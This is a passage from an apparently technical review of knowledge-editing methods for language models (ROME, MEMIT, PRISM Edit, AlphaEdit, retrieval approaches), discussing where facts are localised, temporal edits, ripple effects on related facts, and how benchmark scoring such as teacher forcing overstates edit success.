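Trying several layers is an easier way to choose one. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, to edit each fact at every layer and find its best one. They then looked for the single layer that did best over a whole benchmark. On most benchmarks, edits at that single layer succeeded on more than 95 percent of edited prompts. The hardest benchmark was WikiBio, which consists of biographical text. There, the single layer in GPT-2 XL succeeded on 82.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the best layer for each fact and 68.9 percent for the layer chosen by causal tracing.

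In that comparison, Datta and colleagues picked the fixed layer using the test questions, which gives it an advantage over tracing. But they found that a layer picked on one set of questions usually does well on others. They also propose a way to find a good layer that takes less computation, using gradients for both the old and the new answer. This is still a kind of localisation, but it uses the answer the editor wants to write as well as the one the model already recalls.

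### Does a successful edit show where something is stored?

Researchers also reason in the other direction, taking a change in the answer after they change a component as evidence that the component handles that kind of information. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca 7B, an early chat model.

They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and chose the 16 whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a vector based on the average difference between the activations for true and false answers made the model more truthful. The same method worked much less well on random sets of 16 heads, which seems to confirm that the probes found the right heads.

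Wang and Veitch then replaced the recipe with training to find the best possible change at a given set of heads. The random heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training without restrictions on heads. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each about as effective as the full training, and none of these five had scored well on the probes.

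This weakens one of the arguments for temporal heads. When Park and colleagues added a recorded vector to every head in turn, layer 18 head 3 of Llama 2 corrected the most answers. But they used the same method for every head, and a vector trained for another head might work equally well. Truthfulness is a broad behaviour, though, so fewer heads may be able to switch a specific fact to the right year. The objection also doesn't affect the separate evidence from disabling heads.

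The test in which Huang and colleagues inserted PRISM Edit's vector at layer 8 has a similar gap. The vector gave the right answer to all three prompts for 98 of 100 facts, compared with 4 when they inserted nothing and 2 with a random vector of the same length. This shows that the vector's content matters, but not that layer 8 does, because every control used the same layer and token. The model already gave 92 percent of the historical answers with nothing inserted, so the vector succeeded by adding the new answer without losing the old one.

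PRISM Edit's success on other models is also weak evidence for the tracing behind it. It had the highest joint score on real changes in all four models among the methods that rewrite the original weights, but Huang and colleagues report that the edited layers match the tracing peaks only for Llama 3 and GPT-J. To test whether tracing helped, they could keep the loss for the three prompts but edit layers where the tracing effect is weak.

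### Can an edit at the subject tell two dates apart?

Huang and colleagues traced dated facts through Llama 3 8B and found that attention carries the date to the final position mainly around layers 10 to 15, before it brings in information about the subject at layer 16. In GPT-J, the date's path also becomes active before the subject's.

They infer that the model applies the date only after the subject has arrived. As further evidence, they note that the states at the final position under an old and a new date become more alike in the middle layers and then diverge near the top. But the top layers prepare the next word, and the two prompts have different answers, so some divergence there would occur however the model combined the date with the subject.

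Their argument about editing starts from the subject's own state, which barely changes with the date (a cosine of at least 0.97 in layers 4 to 8). Let $k_{new}$ and $k_{old}$ be the keys at the subject's last token under a new and an old date, and let $\Delta W$ be any change to the matrix. Then

$$\|\Delta W k_{new} - \Delta W k_{old}\| \le \|\Delta W\|\,\|k_{new} - k_{old}\|,$$

where $\|\Delta W\|$ is the most that the change can stretch a vector. If the two keys are almost equal, the right side is almost zero, and the edit adds nearly the same thing under both dates. They call this "a geometric limit of the representation space" and say it is why METO fails.

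The strength of this argument depends on word order. In "The president of the United States in 2023 was", the date follows the subject, so the state at "States" can't depend on the year. The keys for 2023 and 2026 are therefore identical, so the right side is exactly zero and no change to the matrix can make it return different values for the two years. Only later parts of the network can make the answers differ.

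If the date comes first, as in "In 2023, the president of the United States was", the keys can differ. For two keys of length one with a cosine of 0.97, the distance is

$$\|k_{new} - k_{old}\| = \sqrt{2 - 2(0.97)} \approx 0.245 .$$

To make the two outputs differ by 1, the edit has to stretch this difference by a factor of at least $1/0.245$, or about 4. For keys at right angles, a factor of 0.71 would be enough. So the edit is still possible, but it needs to be much larger.

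The two-dimensional example from earlier sections shows what such an edit looks like. The matrix starts as before, with the first output coordinate favouring Biden and the second favouring Trump. Take

$$k_{old} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_{new} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.97 \\ 0.243 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -7.98 \\ 0 & 8.23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix returns (2, 0) for the old date and (0, 2) for the new one, as a temporal edit should. But the change stretches some vectors by a factor of 10.8, compared with 2.8 for the earlier edit that stored Trump alone. This distorts the outputs for other keys. The output for the key (0, 1) was (0, 1) before the edit and is now about (−8, 8.2). If the key of an undated prompt lay halfway between the two dated keys, its output would be about (1, 1), which favours neither president.

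These figures only illustrate the argument, because Huang and colleagues measured the cosine between hidden states, not keys. The model computes a key by applying a matrix and a nonlinear function to a hidden state, which could move the two keys closer together or further apart.

ROME also weights each direction by how rarely other keys use it, which ordinary cosine does not. In the example, if keys use both directions equally, an edit for the new date changes the output for the old date 97 percent as much as it changes the output for the new date. If the keys' average squared value along the second coordinate is 0.05 instead of 1, that share falls to 46 percent. Two keys with high cosine similarity can therefore be fairly easy to separate if they differ in a direction that other keys rarely use.

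An editor may also discard the difference between two dated requests. PRISM Edit's published algorithm calculates a key from random text followed by the subject, as ROME does. An editor that handled two dated requests this way would use the same key for both, even when the date came first in the prompt. The failure would then come partly from the editor's procedure, not only from the model's geometry.

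### The exception on GPT-J

Separate edits for each date can sometimes work. When AlphaEdit received the old and new answers as two requests, its joint score on real changes was 95.3 percent in GPT-J but 19.4 percent in Llama 3.

The GPT-J result has two likely explanations. The keys for the two dates may be further apart in GPT-J than in Llama 3, the model the reported cosines come from. Or the edit may store a mixture of the two answers, as in the earlier averaging example, which later layers separate by date. The second explanation would support Huang and colleagues' account of how the model works but undermine their objection to two separate requests.

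A small experiment could tell these explanations apart. After editing GPT-J with AlphaEdit, researchers could ask each dated question twice, with the date before the subject and then after it. If the joint score collapsed when the date came last, the edit had depended on differences between the keys. If the score stayed high, the later layers were responsible for it. Researchers would also need unedited scores for both word orders, in case GPT-J does worse on one of them even without the edit.

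The low score on Llama 3 matches the argument's prediction, but it doesn't establish that similar keys are the cause. PRISM Edit avoids the problem by design and still reaches only 37.4 percent on that model.

Park and colleagues also disagree about the state of the subject. They traced dated prompts in Llama 2, such as one about Lionel Messi's team in 1999. Restoring the states of the subject and the year together did the most to bring back the right answer, with strong effects around layers 10 to 20. They conclude that the model treats a subject in a given year almost as a separate entity. But restoring both states together can't show that the subject's state alone contains the year. The experiment by Niwa and colleagues is better evidence on this point because they copied only the subject's state.

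Both results indicate that the year and subject are combined in the middle layers, above the layers that PRISM Edit changes in Llama 3. Keys for different dates might be easier to tell apart there. ROME's high scores across most of GPT-J suggest that editing a later layer could still change the answer, at least for undated facts. Storing a separate value for each date might therefore work better at a layer where tracing finds a weaker effect for the subject.

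### Which layers need the date?

Another disagreement is about how information from the date reaches the answer. In Llama 2, disabling the temporal heads at layers 15 and 18 lowered the average score on dated facts by about four points. Huang and colleagues cite this finding to support their account, but one of their experiments seems to conflict with it.

One experiment edited Llama 3 8B with PRISM Edit, then stopped the final position from attending to the words that express the date, in one range of layers at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 100 facts from the dated version of CounterFact.

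| Layers where they cut attention to the date | Current, dated | Historical, dated | Current, undated | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 92 | 76 | 74 |
| 2 to 8 | 30 | 66 | 76 | 23 |
| 9 to 15 | 79 | 92 | 76 | 74 |
| 16 to 31 | 83 | 89 | 76 | 73 |

Tracing showed the strongest flow of date information around layers 10 to 15, but cutting that flow did not change the joint score. Tracing measures whether one activation can repair an answer after the date has been scrambled, while cutting measures whether the model can still answer without a given connection. If the final position already has the date by layer 8, the later flow may be redundant. As with undated facts, the peak in a tracing map was a poor guide to where an intervention would have an effect.

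Undated prompts contain no date words, so there was nothing to cut and their score could not have changed. The steady score therefore doesn't support Huang and colleagues' view that the cut left the edit itself intact.

The drop for layers 2 to 8 is also hard to interpret. If the cut only hid the date, the model should treat a current question like an undated one and get about 76 percent right, but it got 30 percent. The verb tense, which the cut left in place, may have pushed the model towards one answer, or the cut may have disturbed the final position more generally. Cutting attention to an equal number of other words would help distinguish these possibilities.

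### How both results could be right

The difference between the models probably doesn't explain the conflict. Park and colleagues also found temporal heads in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B, at layer 18, head 15, and layer 23, head 26. Both are in layers 16 to 31, where cutting attention to the date had almost no effect. However, their tool did not fully support this model, so the circuits were less detailed. The edited model may also use dates differently from the original, because PRISM Edit chose its vector to work with whatever date signals reached the later layers.

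The interventions differ more. Disabling a head removes everything it carries, from every token to every position, while the cut removed only the direct connections from the date to the final position. By layer 16, the subject's state may already contain the year, so a temporal head could still pass the year on after the cut by attending to the subject. This fits Park and colleagues' report that the heads attend to both the date and the subject.

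Park and colleagues also used different questions, which asked about particular years from 1996 to 2020. In the dated version of CounterFact, both prompts can name the same year, so a head that responds to specific years might make little difference there.

Finally, disabling the heads had only a small effect. Park and colleagues measured how probability shifted among a list of candidates, and a shift of four or five points will often leave the top answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues checked only whether the model produced the right name for each of 100 facts. Their score of 74 percent has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so their test could easily miss an effect of that size.

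The indirect route through the subject seems the most likely explanation, because Niwa and colleagues found evidence that the subject's state carries the year. Researchers could test it on one model, Llama 3 8B, with one set of prompts that name different years before the subject. They would disable the two temporal heads, then restore them and cut only selected connections within them. The table shows what each account predicts for dated facts.

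| Change to the two heads | If they read the date directly | If they read it through the subject | If the model doesn't need them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable them completely | Scores fall | Scores fall | No change |
| Cut attention from the final position to the date | Scores fall | No change | No change |
| Cut attention from the final position to the subject | Little change | Scores fall | No change |

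Timeless facts would serve as a control, because cutting attention to the subject could also remove other information. Making the same change to random heads in the same layers would show how much damage any such change does. The experiment should record both the probabilities and the generated names before and after editing, since PRISM Edit may have changed which route the model depends on.

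## What happens to related facts

A model can give the right name for both dates and still be inconsistent, because other answers depend on who holds the office. For example, Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister in July 2024. After an editor makes that change in a model, some other answers should change too, and the rest should stay the same.

| Question | Right answer before | Right answer after |
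|---|---|---|
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Akshata Murty | Victoria Starmer |
| Who was the previous prime minister? | Liz Truss | Rishi Sunak |
| Which party is in power? | Conservative | Labour |
| What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London | London |
| When did Sunak become prime minister? | October 2022 | October 2022 |
| Who is the president of France? | Emmanuel Macron | Emmanuel Macron |

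If an edit makes Keir Starmer the UK prime minister, the model can infer that the governing party has changed only if it knows that Starmer leads the Labour Party. The change of prime minister isn't enough by itself, since the Conservatives stayed in power when Rishi Sunak took office in 2022.

An edit can go wrong in two ways. The model may name Starmer as prime minister but still name Akshata Murty as the prime minister's wife, which is a missing ripple effect. Or it may stop naming London as the capital, which is leakage, a change in a fact that should have stayed the same. An editor that changes very little will cause little leakage but may miss most ripple effects, so both failures need to be measured.

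### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for both failures. The benchmark has six criteria, which the table applies to the prime minister example.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts linked to the edit by a logical rule also change | The office that Keir Starmer holds is prime minister |
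| Compositionality I | The model combines the edit with facts about the new object | The prime minister's wife is Victoria Starmer |
| Compositionality II | The model combines the edit with a fact that leads to its subject | The prime minister of the country where Stonehenge stands is Keir Starmer |
| Subject aliasing | The edit also works under the subject's other names | The prime minister of Britain is Keir Starmer |
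| Preservation | Other right answers to the same question remain | Does not apply, because a country has one prime minister at a time |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject stay the same | The capital is London |

The Preservation test covers only relations that can have several objects at once, such as siblings, so it doesn't check whether the model still knows that Sunak was prime minister in 2023.

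The paper's abstract gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the paper's statistics add up to 4,000. Half are real facts that had recently entered Wikidata, and half are false facts about random or popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model could already give the other facts involved. In the example, the question about the prime minister's wife would count only if the model could already name Starmer's wife. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, averaged over the three kinds of edit.

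| Editor | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

Aliases were much easier, with at least 86.8 percent correct in every setting. Later papers disagree about which criterion is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) identifies the two kinds of compositionality as the hardest, while *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical generalisation. In GPT-2 XL, the two kinds of compositionality are hardest for MEND, and logical generalisation is hardest for ROME and MEMIT.

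The researchers also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, this scored 29 points higher than ROME in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX. With popular subjects in LLaMA, logical generalisation was 57.2 percent with the prompt and 22.0 percent with ROME, and relation specificity was 78.0 and 20.6 percent, so the prompt caused more of the wanted changes and fewer of the unwanted ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because each method was tested only on the edits that had succeeded with it.

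When a ripple effect fails, the model does not always give the old answer. Among 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, 20.5 percent were the old answer, 45 percent were phrases such as "unknown", and 34.5 percent were other wrong names or unrelated text. This sample could include questions like the one about the capital, where the old answer is right and can't count as an error, so old answers probably make up more than 20.5 percent of failed ripple effects.

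### MQuAKE

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, studied multi-step questions, such as who is married to the British prime minister. One part of their benchmark, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes. To find them, they compared versions of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 and kept six relations in which a difference was likely to reflect a change in the world. This gave 1,868 cases, of which 1,421 need two steps, 445 need three and 2 need four.

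Comparing two snapshots can miss a change in between. One example replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, but Liz Truss held the office for seven weeks between them. An editor who relied only on the snapshots would wrongly record Johnson as Sunak's predecessor.

Zhong and colleagues kept only cases in which GPT-J knew each separate fact before editing. They asked each question in three wordings and counted a case as correct if the model got any of them right. The table shows percentages when one case is edited at a time. The last column shows results when the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

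| Editor | Edited fact | Every separate fact | Multi-step question | Multi-step, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old answers) | – | 100.0 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.5 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 98.5 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 97.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 98.9 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

Before editing, GPT-J answered only about a third of the multi-step questions, which require combining facts. ROME and MEMIT reduced that to almost none. After ROME's edits, the model could state every fact in the chain in 97.7 percent of cases but combine them in only 0.3 percent. The drop was smaller when the edits inserted false facts, where ROME lowered the multi-step score from 40.5 to 7.4 percent.

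The researchers also proposed an alternative, MeLLo, which stores the edits as sentences and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It breaks a question into steps and has the model give a tentative answer to each one. It then retrieves the stored edit most similar to that step and asks the model whether the edit contradicts the answer. If it does, the model uses the edited fact instead.

On GPT-J, MeLLo answered 85.9 percent of the multi-step questions when it stored the edit for one case, but only 30.7 percent when it stored the edits for all 1,868. With GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, MeLLo's accuracy fell only from 91.1 to 85.5 percent. The accuracy of MEND, the best weight editor in this test, fell from 38.2 to 4.6 percent on GPT-J.

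Both benchmarks and these scores date from 2023. Some newer papers still test older models. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) tested GPT-J, Vicuna 7B and Falcon 7B on MQuAKE, so even recent MQuAKE scores can be a poor guide to current models.

### Why the second step fails

One explanation is that the second lookup happens where the edit doesn't reach. ROME edits an early layer of GPT-J. In the prompt "The spouse of the prime minister of the United Kingdom is", that layer now adds a vector at "Kingdom" that makes "Starmer" more probable at the end of the prompt.

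To name Keir Starmer's wife, the model needs a second lookup with Starmer as the subject. If his name were in the prompt, the model's lower layers would process it and produce the key for facts about him. Instead, his name exists only as part of a vector that appears after those layers have run. The later layers might do the second lookup, but ROME optimizes the vector to produce his name as an answer, without requiring it to work as a key for facts about him.

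It also matters whether the edited fact comes first or second. In "The prime minister of the country where Stonehenge stands is", it comes second. The model must first identify the country as the United Kingdom, and it may do so above the edited layer. In that case, the edited matrix never receives the right key, and a later, unedited layer can supply "Rishi Sunak".

If this is right, writing the same edit into several layers should help most when the edited fact is needed in the second step of a question. The experiments in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) can test this. They separate 240 two-step questions in which GPT-J needs the edited fact first from 359 in which it needs the fact second, and they vary the edited layer and the number of repeated edits.

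Written reasoning raised ROME's score on MQuAKE-T from 0.3 to 11.3 percent, which fits this explanation. Once the model has written "Keir Starmer", the name is ordinary text that every layer can process. The score was still far below the unedited model's 46.8 percent, so the missing lookup can't be the whole problem.

Leakage might explain some of the remaining wrong answers. A question about the prime minister's wife also mentions the United Kingdom, so the edited layer adds the same vector and may push the model to answer "Keir Starmer" again. MQuAKE's accuracy scores don't show how often this happened, because they count all wrong answers alike.

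### Leakage to facts about the same subject

The relation specificity scores in RippleEdits are good evidence that editing one relation disturbs others. The scores come from questions about the edited subject but not the edited relation, all of which the unedited model answered correctly. After one ROME edit, GPT-2 XL answered only 37.6 percent of them correctly. If the same rate applied to the United Kingdom, editing its prime minister would make the model lose more than half of its other correct answers about the country.

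The damage measured on CounterFact was much smaller. On the same model, ROME lowered the score for neighbouring subjects by less than three points. The two benchmarks count success differently, but the results probably differ mainly because CounterFact's locality questions are about other subjects, which have different keys.

ROME's formula predicts this pattern, because the factor $\alpha$ scales the edit by how similar the current key is to the edited one. This factor should be small for a question about France. A question about the capital of the United Kingdom has the same subject as the edited fact, so $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the edit applies almost in full.

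Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original layer returns three scores for the United Kingdom: 2 for "Sunak", 0 for "Starmer" and 3 for "London". ROME searches for a new value that makes Starmer the answer and keeps the United Kingdom recognisable as a country. Both (0, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1) might meet these conditions, because the search doesn't check the capital. If it returns (0, 2, 1), London's score falls from 3 to 1, and another city could overtake it.

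Gradients give a more general way to predict both failures. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the edited answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, and let $g_B$ be the same for another answer. If an editor moves the weights a small step $\eta g_A$, the other answer's log-probability changes by about

$$\Delta \log p(B) \approx \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B .$$

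Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and this product is 0.02 for "Victoria Starmer" as the prime minister's wife and −0.3 for "London" as the capital. The first probability rises by about 2 percent, which is far too little, so the edit misses a ripple effect. The second falls by about a quarter, which is leakage. The calculation treats the edit as a small gradient step, so it is only a rough guide to ROME.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) uses the similarity of such gradients (GradSim) to study which related facts change after an edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations between the model's internal vectors. In both accounts, an edit spreads to facts that are close to it inside the network, which need not be the facts that logically depend on it.

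### Results from 2026

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both failures on newer models. They had each model write a full answer and used a second model to judge whether the answer's meaning was correct. Their "portability" score covers aliases, reversed relations and other consequences of an edit. The table shows percentages for single ZsRE edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

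| Editor | Edited question | Consequences | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 4.0 | 15.5 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 85.0 | 41.9 | 15.5 |

The paper defines locality as the share of answers that match the unedited model's. The unedited model should therefore score 100 percent, but its score is 15.5, which suggests that the last column shows the share of correct answers instead.

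GRACE left the answers to unrelated questions unchanged but got none of the consequences of an edit right, as expected from a method that acts only on questions close to the stored one. ROME got more of the consequences right but lost most of the correct answers to unrelated questions. SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), which retrieves stored text and puts it in the prompt, did best on the consequences and lost no accuracy on unrelated facts, but it still got more than half of the consequences wrong.

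SCR leads partly because its edits succeed more often. For both SCR and ROME, the score on consequences is about half the score on edited questions. But on Llama 2 13B, which does not write out long reasoning, ROME scored 57.4 percent on edited questions and 7.7 percent on consequences. This difference between the two models resembles the effect of written reasoning in MQuAKE, though the models also differ in other ways. Reasoning can also undo an edit. Ren and colleagues describe cases in which an edited model could give the new answer directly but returned to the outdated fact while reasoning.

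They also ran many edits in sequence on a dataset of false facts from Cohen and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit scored 8.1 percent on consequences and SCR scored 32.9 percent. AlphaEdit's score on unrelated facts fell from 30.2 to 1.3 percent, but the drop reflects both leakage from single edits and damage that builds up over a long sequence.

Feng and colleagues tested longer chains with a benchmark called TRACK. Each of its 500 Wikipedia questions requires two to six facts, taken from Wikidata in September 2025. The researchers identified which of these facts a model lacked, then supplied them, mostly in the prompt. They also fine-tuned models on the missing facts by adding small trainable matrices to the attention layers, but did not test ROME or any other locate-then-edit method.

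A model passed a question only if its final answer was right and its reasoning agreed with every required fact. The table shows the percentage of Wikipedia questions passed.

| Model | No new facts | Fine-tuned | Missing facts in the prompt | Prompt with facts for all 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 10.4 | 77.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9 | – | 70.8 | 70.8 |

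The models therefore differed much more than the paper's small overall gains suggest. On Wikipedia questions, facts in the prompt helped Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini greatly but Llama 3.2 hardly at all. A long list of mostly irrelevant facts then lowered Qwen3-8B's score by a third, while GPT-4.1 mini's stayed the same.

Fine-tuning had almost no effect. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's reasoning agreed with all the required facts for only 10.3 percent of questions, compared with 78.9 percent when the prompt contained them. In most cases the model seems not to have used the new facts, so the result isn't good evidence that the models failed to combine them.

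The stricter scoring matters because an outdated model can be right by accident. A model that still named Johnson as prime minister while Sunak held the office would correctly name the Conservatives as the party in power. Without any new facts, Qwen3-8B gave the right final answer to 26.8 percent of the Wikipedia questions but passed the stricter scoring on only 10.3 percent.

### Related facts under two dates

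Temporal editing makes these tests harder because the consequences of the old fact are still true for the period when it held. After the edit, the model should name Victoria Starmer as the prime minister's wife in 2025 but still name Akshata Murty for 2023.

| Question after the edit | Right answer | Where researchers have tested this kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Who was prime minister in 2023? | Rishi Sunak | AToKe, TimeConflict and MTKE |
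| Who is married to the prime minister? | Victoria Starmer | MQuAKE-T |
| Who was married to the prime minister in 2023? | Akshata Murty | *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing*, with a system that retrieves facts |
| What is the capital? | London | RippleEdits, with edits that have no dates |

The main scores from AToKe, TimeConflict and MTKE measure whether a model names the right object of the edited relation at a given time, not whether its other answers are consistent with that object. MQuAKE-T tests the consequences of real changes, but it accepts only the answer that is right after the edit, so erasing the historical answer would not lower an editor's score.

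The TimeConflict comparison of PRISM Edit with other editors doesn't include scores for questions like the last three in the table. There are reasons to expect errors on all three. PRISM Edit writes one vector for the subject and chooses it using prompts about the edited relation. A question about the capital would produce nearly the same key and so get nearly the same vector, although the penalty on disruptive changes may limit the damage.

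The question about 2023 could be harder still. According to Huang and colleagues, the model applies the date only after it has retrieved the subject. The vector would then become "Sunak" or "Starmer" only in the later layers, leaving few layers to look up his wife. If so, written reasoning should help even more with dated questions than it did in MQuAKE-T, because the model could write the name first and then start a new lookup from the text.

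A fair test would also need dates for the second fact. Boris Johnson married Carrie Symonds in May 2021, almost two years after he became prime minister, so the answer to "Who is married to the prime minister?" changed while the prime minister stayed the same. An editor that stores only the dates of each term in office would miss that change.

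## How much the reported scores measure

An editing method can score close to 100 percent on a benchmark and still leave a model that answers badly in use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after single edits to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, ROME scored 95.5 percent under the usual test and 58.5 percent when the model had to write its own answers. Both tests used the same edits and facts, but they differed in how they asked the question, obtained the answer and marked it.

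### Teacher forcing

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, so the model never has to produce the whole answer itself. For example, if an edit should make Olivia Chow the mayor of Toronto and each part of a name is one token, the evaluator supplies "Olivia" when testing whether the model predicts "Chow".

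| Step | What the model receives | Its top choice | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Who is the mayor of Toronto?" | John | Wrong |
| 2 | The same question, followed by "Olivia" | Chow | Right |

On its own, this model would write "John Tory". Under teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces "John" with "Olivia" and has the model predict the next token, which is now easy. Half the tokens match, so the model scores 50 percent on a question that it gets wrong. If the answer had five tokens and the model missed only the first, it would score 80 percent.

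A perfect score is more reliable. If the model's top choice is right at every step, it will also write the answer by itself when given the same prompt, as long as it always picks its top choice. But the test ends with the last token of the right answer, so a model that would write "Olivia Chow lost the election to John Tory" still gets a perfect score.

### The gap in ordinary question answering

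Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three standard question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. They tested six editing methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, making one edit at a time. They ran ROME in its more stable version, R-ROME.

The realistic test adds a task instruction to the question and lets the model write until it stops by itself. A second language model then judges the answer. On Llama 2, the six methods averaged 38.5 percent on QAEdit. Harder questions can't explain much of the gap, because scores also fell on the older benchmarks. Averaged over all three models, they dropped from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on ZsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact.

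To find the cause, the researchers varied parts of the test on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above and adds one more. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add a task instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
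| Let the model write its own answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Have a second model judge the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Stop cutting the answer at the right length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

When the changes are made in this order, removing teacher forcing and removing the cut each lower the average by about 20 points. The sizes of these drops depend on the order, though. Without the task instruction, removing teacher forcing lowers the average by only 4 points, while removing the cut lowers it by 61. The cut therefore hides more errors than teacher forcing does, although Yang and colleagues give both as main causes.

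Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept writing. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and another answered "April 1st" but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". A program could trim simple repetition, so the lowest scores understate how often the edits stored the answer. But a user who reads a right answer followed by a false statement can't tell which part to trust.

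The results were even worse when the researchers made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5 percent across the three models, and the other five methods averaged about 3 percent. On Llama 3, MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, but neither MEMIT nor fine-tuning reached 30 percent after 1,000 edits at any batch size.

### Overfitting to the edited prompt

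Even with realistic marking, a model could pass by naming the new object in reply to every question about the subject, because that is always the right answer to the edited prompt and its paraphrases. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, EVOKE, from questions that mention the edited subject or relation but have a different answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses EVOKE's tasks.

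In the example, the edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. The table gives results for GPT-J with an example of each kind of question. The middle columns show the average probability of the new object, and the last two show how often the right answer was more probable than the new object, all as percentages.

| Question | New object, before | New object, after ROME | Right answer ahead, before | Right answer ahead, after ROME |
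|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.3 | 41.0 | 94.2 | 34.9 |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.6 | 54.2 | 80.4 | 6.8 |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.3 | 2.5 | 84.3 | 79.6 |
| Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | 4.6 | 26.1 | 64.8 | 32.6 |

After the edit, "Steve Jobs" is a likely answer even to a question that asks for a date. ROME ties the new answer much more to the subject than to the relation, as expected, because its key represents only the subject. Plain fine-tuning ties the new answer to the relation too, and gives it an average probability of 56.5 percent on questions like the one about Amazon.

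This also helps explain ROME's near-zero scores on multi-step questions in MQuAKE. The edit brought some of the new knowledge into use, raising the probability of the right answer to the university question from 5.2 to 18.0 percent, but it raised the probability of the new object much more.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Learn the Inference (LTI), which trains the edited model to process the fact much as an unedited model would with the fact in its prompt. On multi-step questions, LTI lowered the probability of ROME's new object from 41.0 to 11.1 percent. The right answer was more probable than the new object in 69.8 percent of cases, still well below the unedited model's 94.2 percent.

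### Negated and true-or-false questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues added two simpler tests. One edit changes the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. In the first test, the model is given "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" to complete. A model that has learned the new fact should not continue with "English". In the second, the model judges whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true.

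They tested nine locate-then-edit methods after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows percentages for the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B. For the plain and negated prompts, these are how often the model gave the new object. WikiCounterfact is another set of false facts.

| Method | CounterFact, plain | CounterFact, negated | CounterFact, judged true | WikiCounterfact, plain | WikiCounterfact, negated |
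|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit | 97.4 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 73.9 | 8.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 65.4 | 4.2 |
| EMMET | 97.0 | 76.7 | 46.1 | 65.1 | 8.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 | 77.5 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 97.7 | 66.9 | 54.4 | 69.8 | 5.4 |
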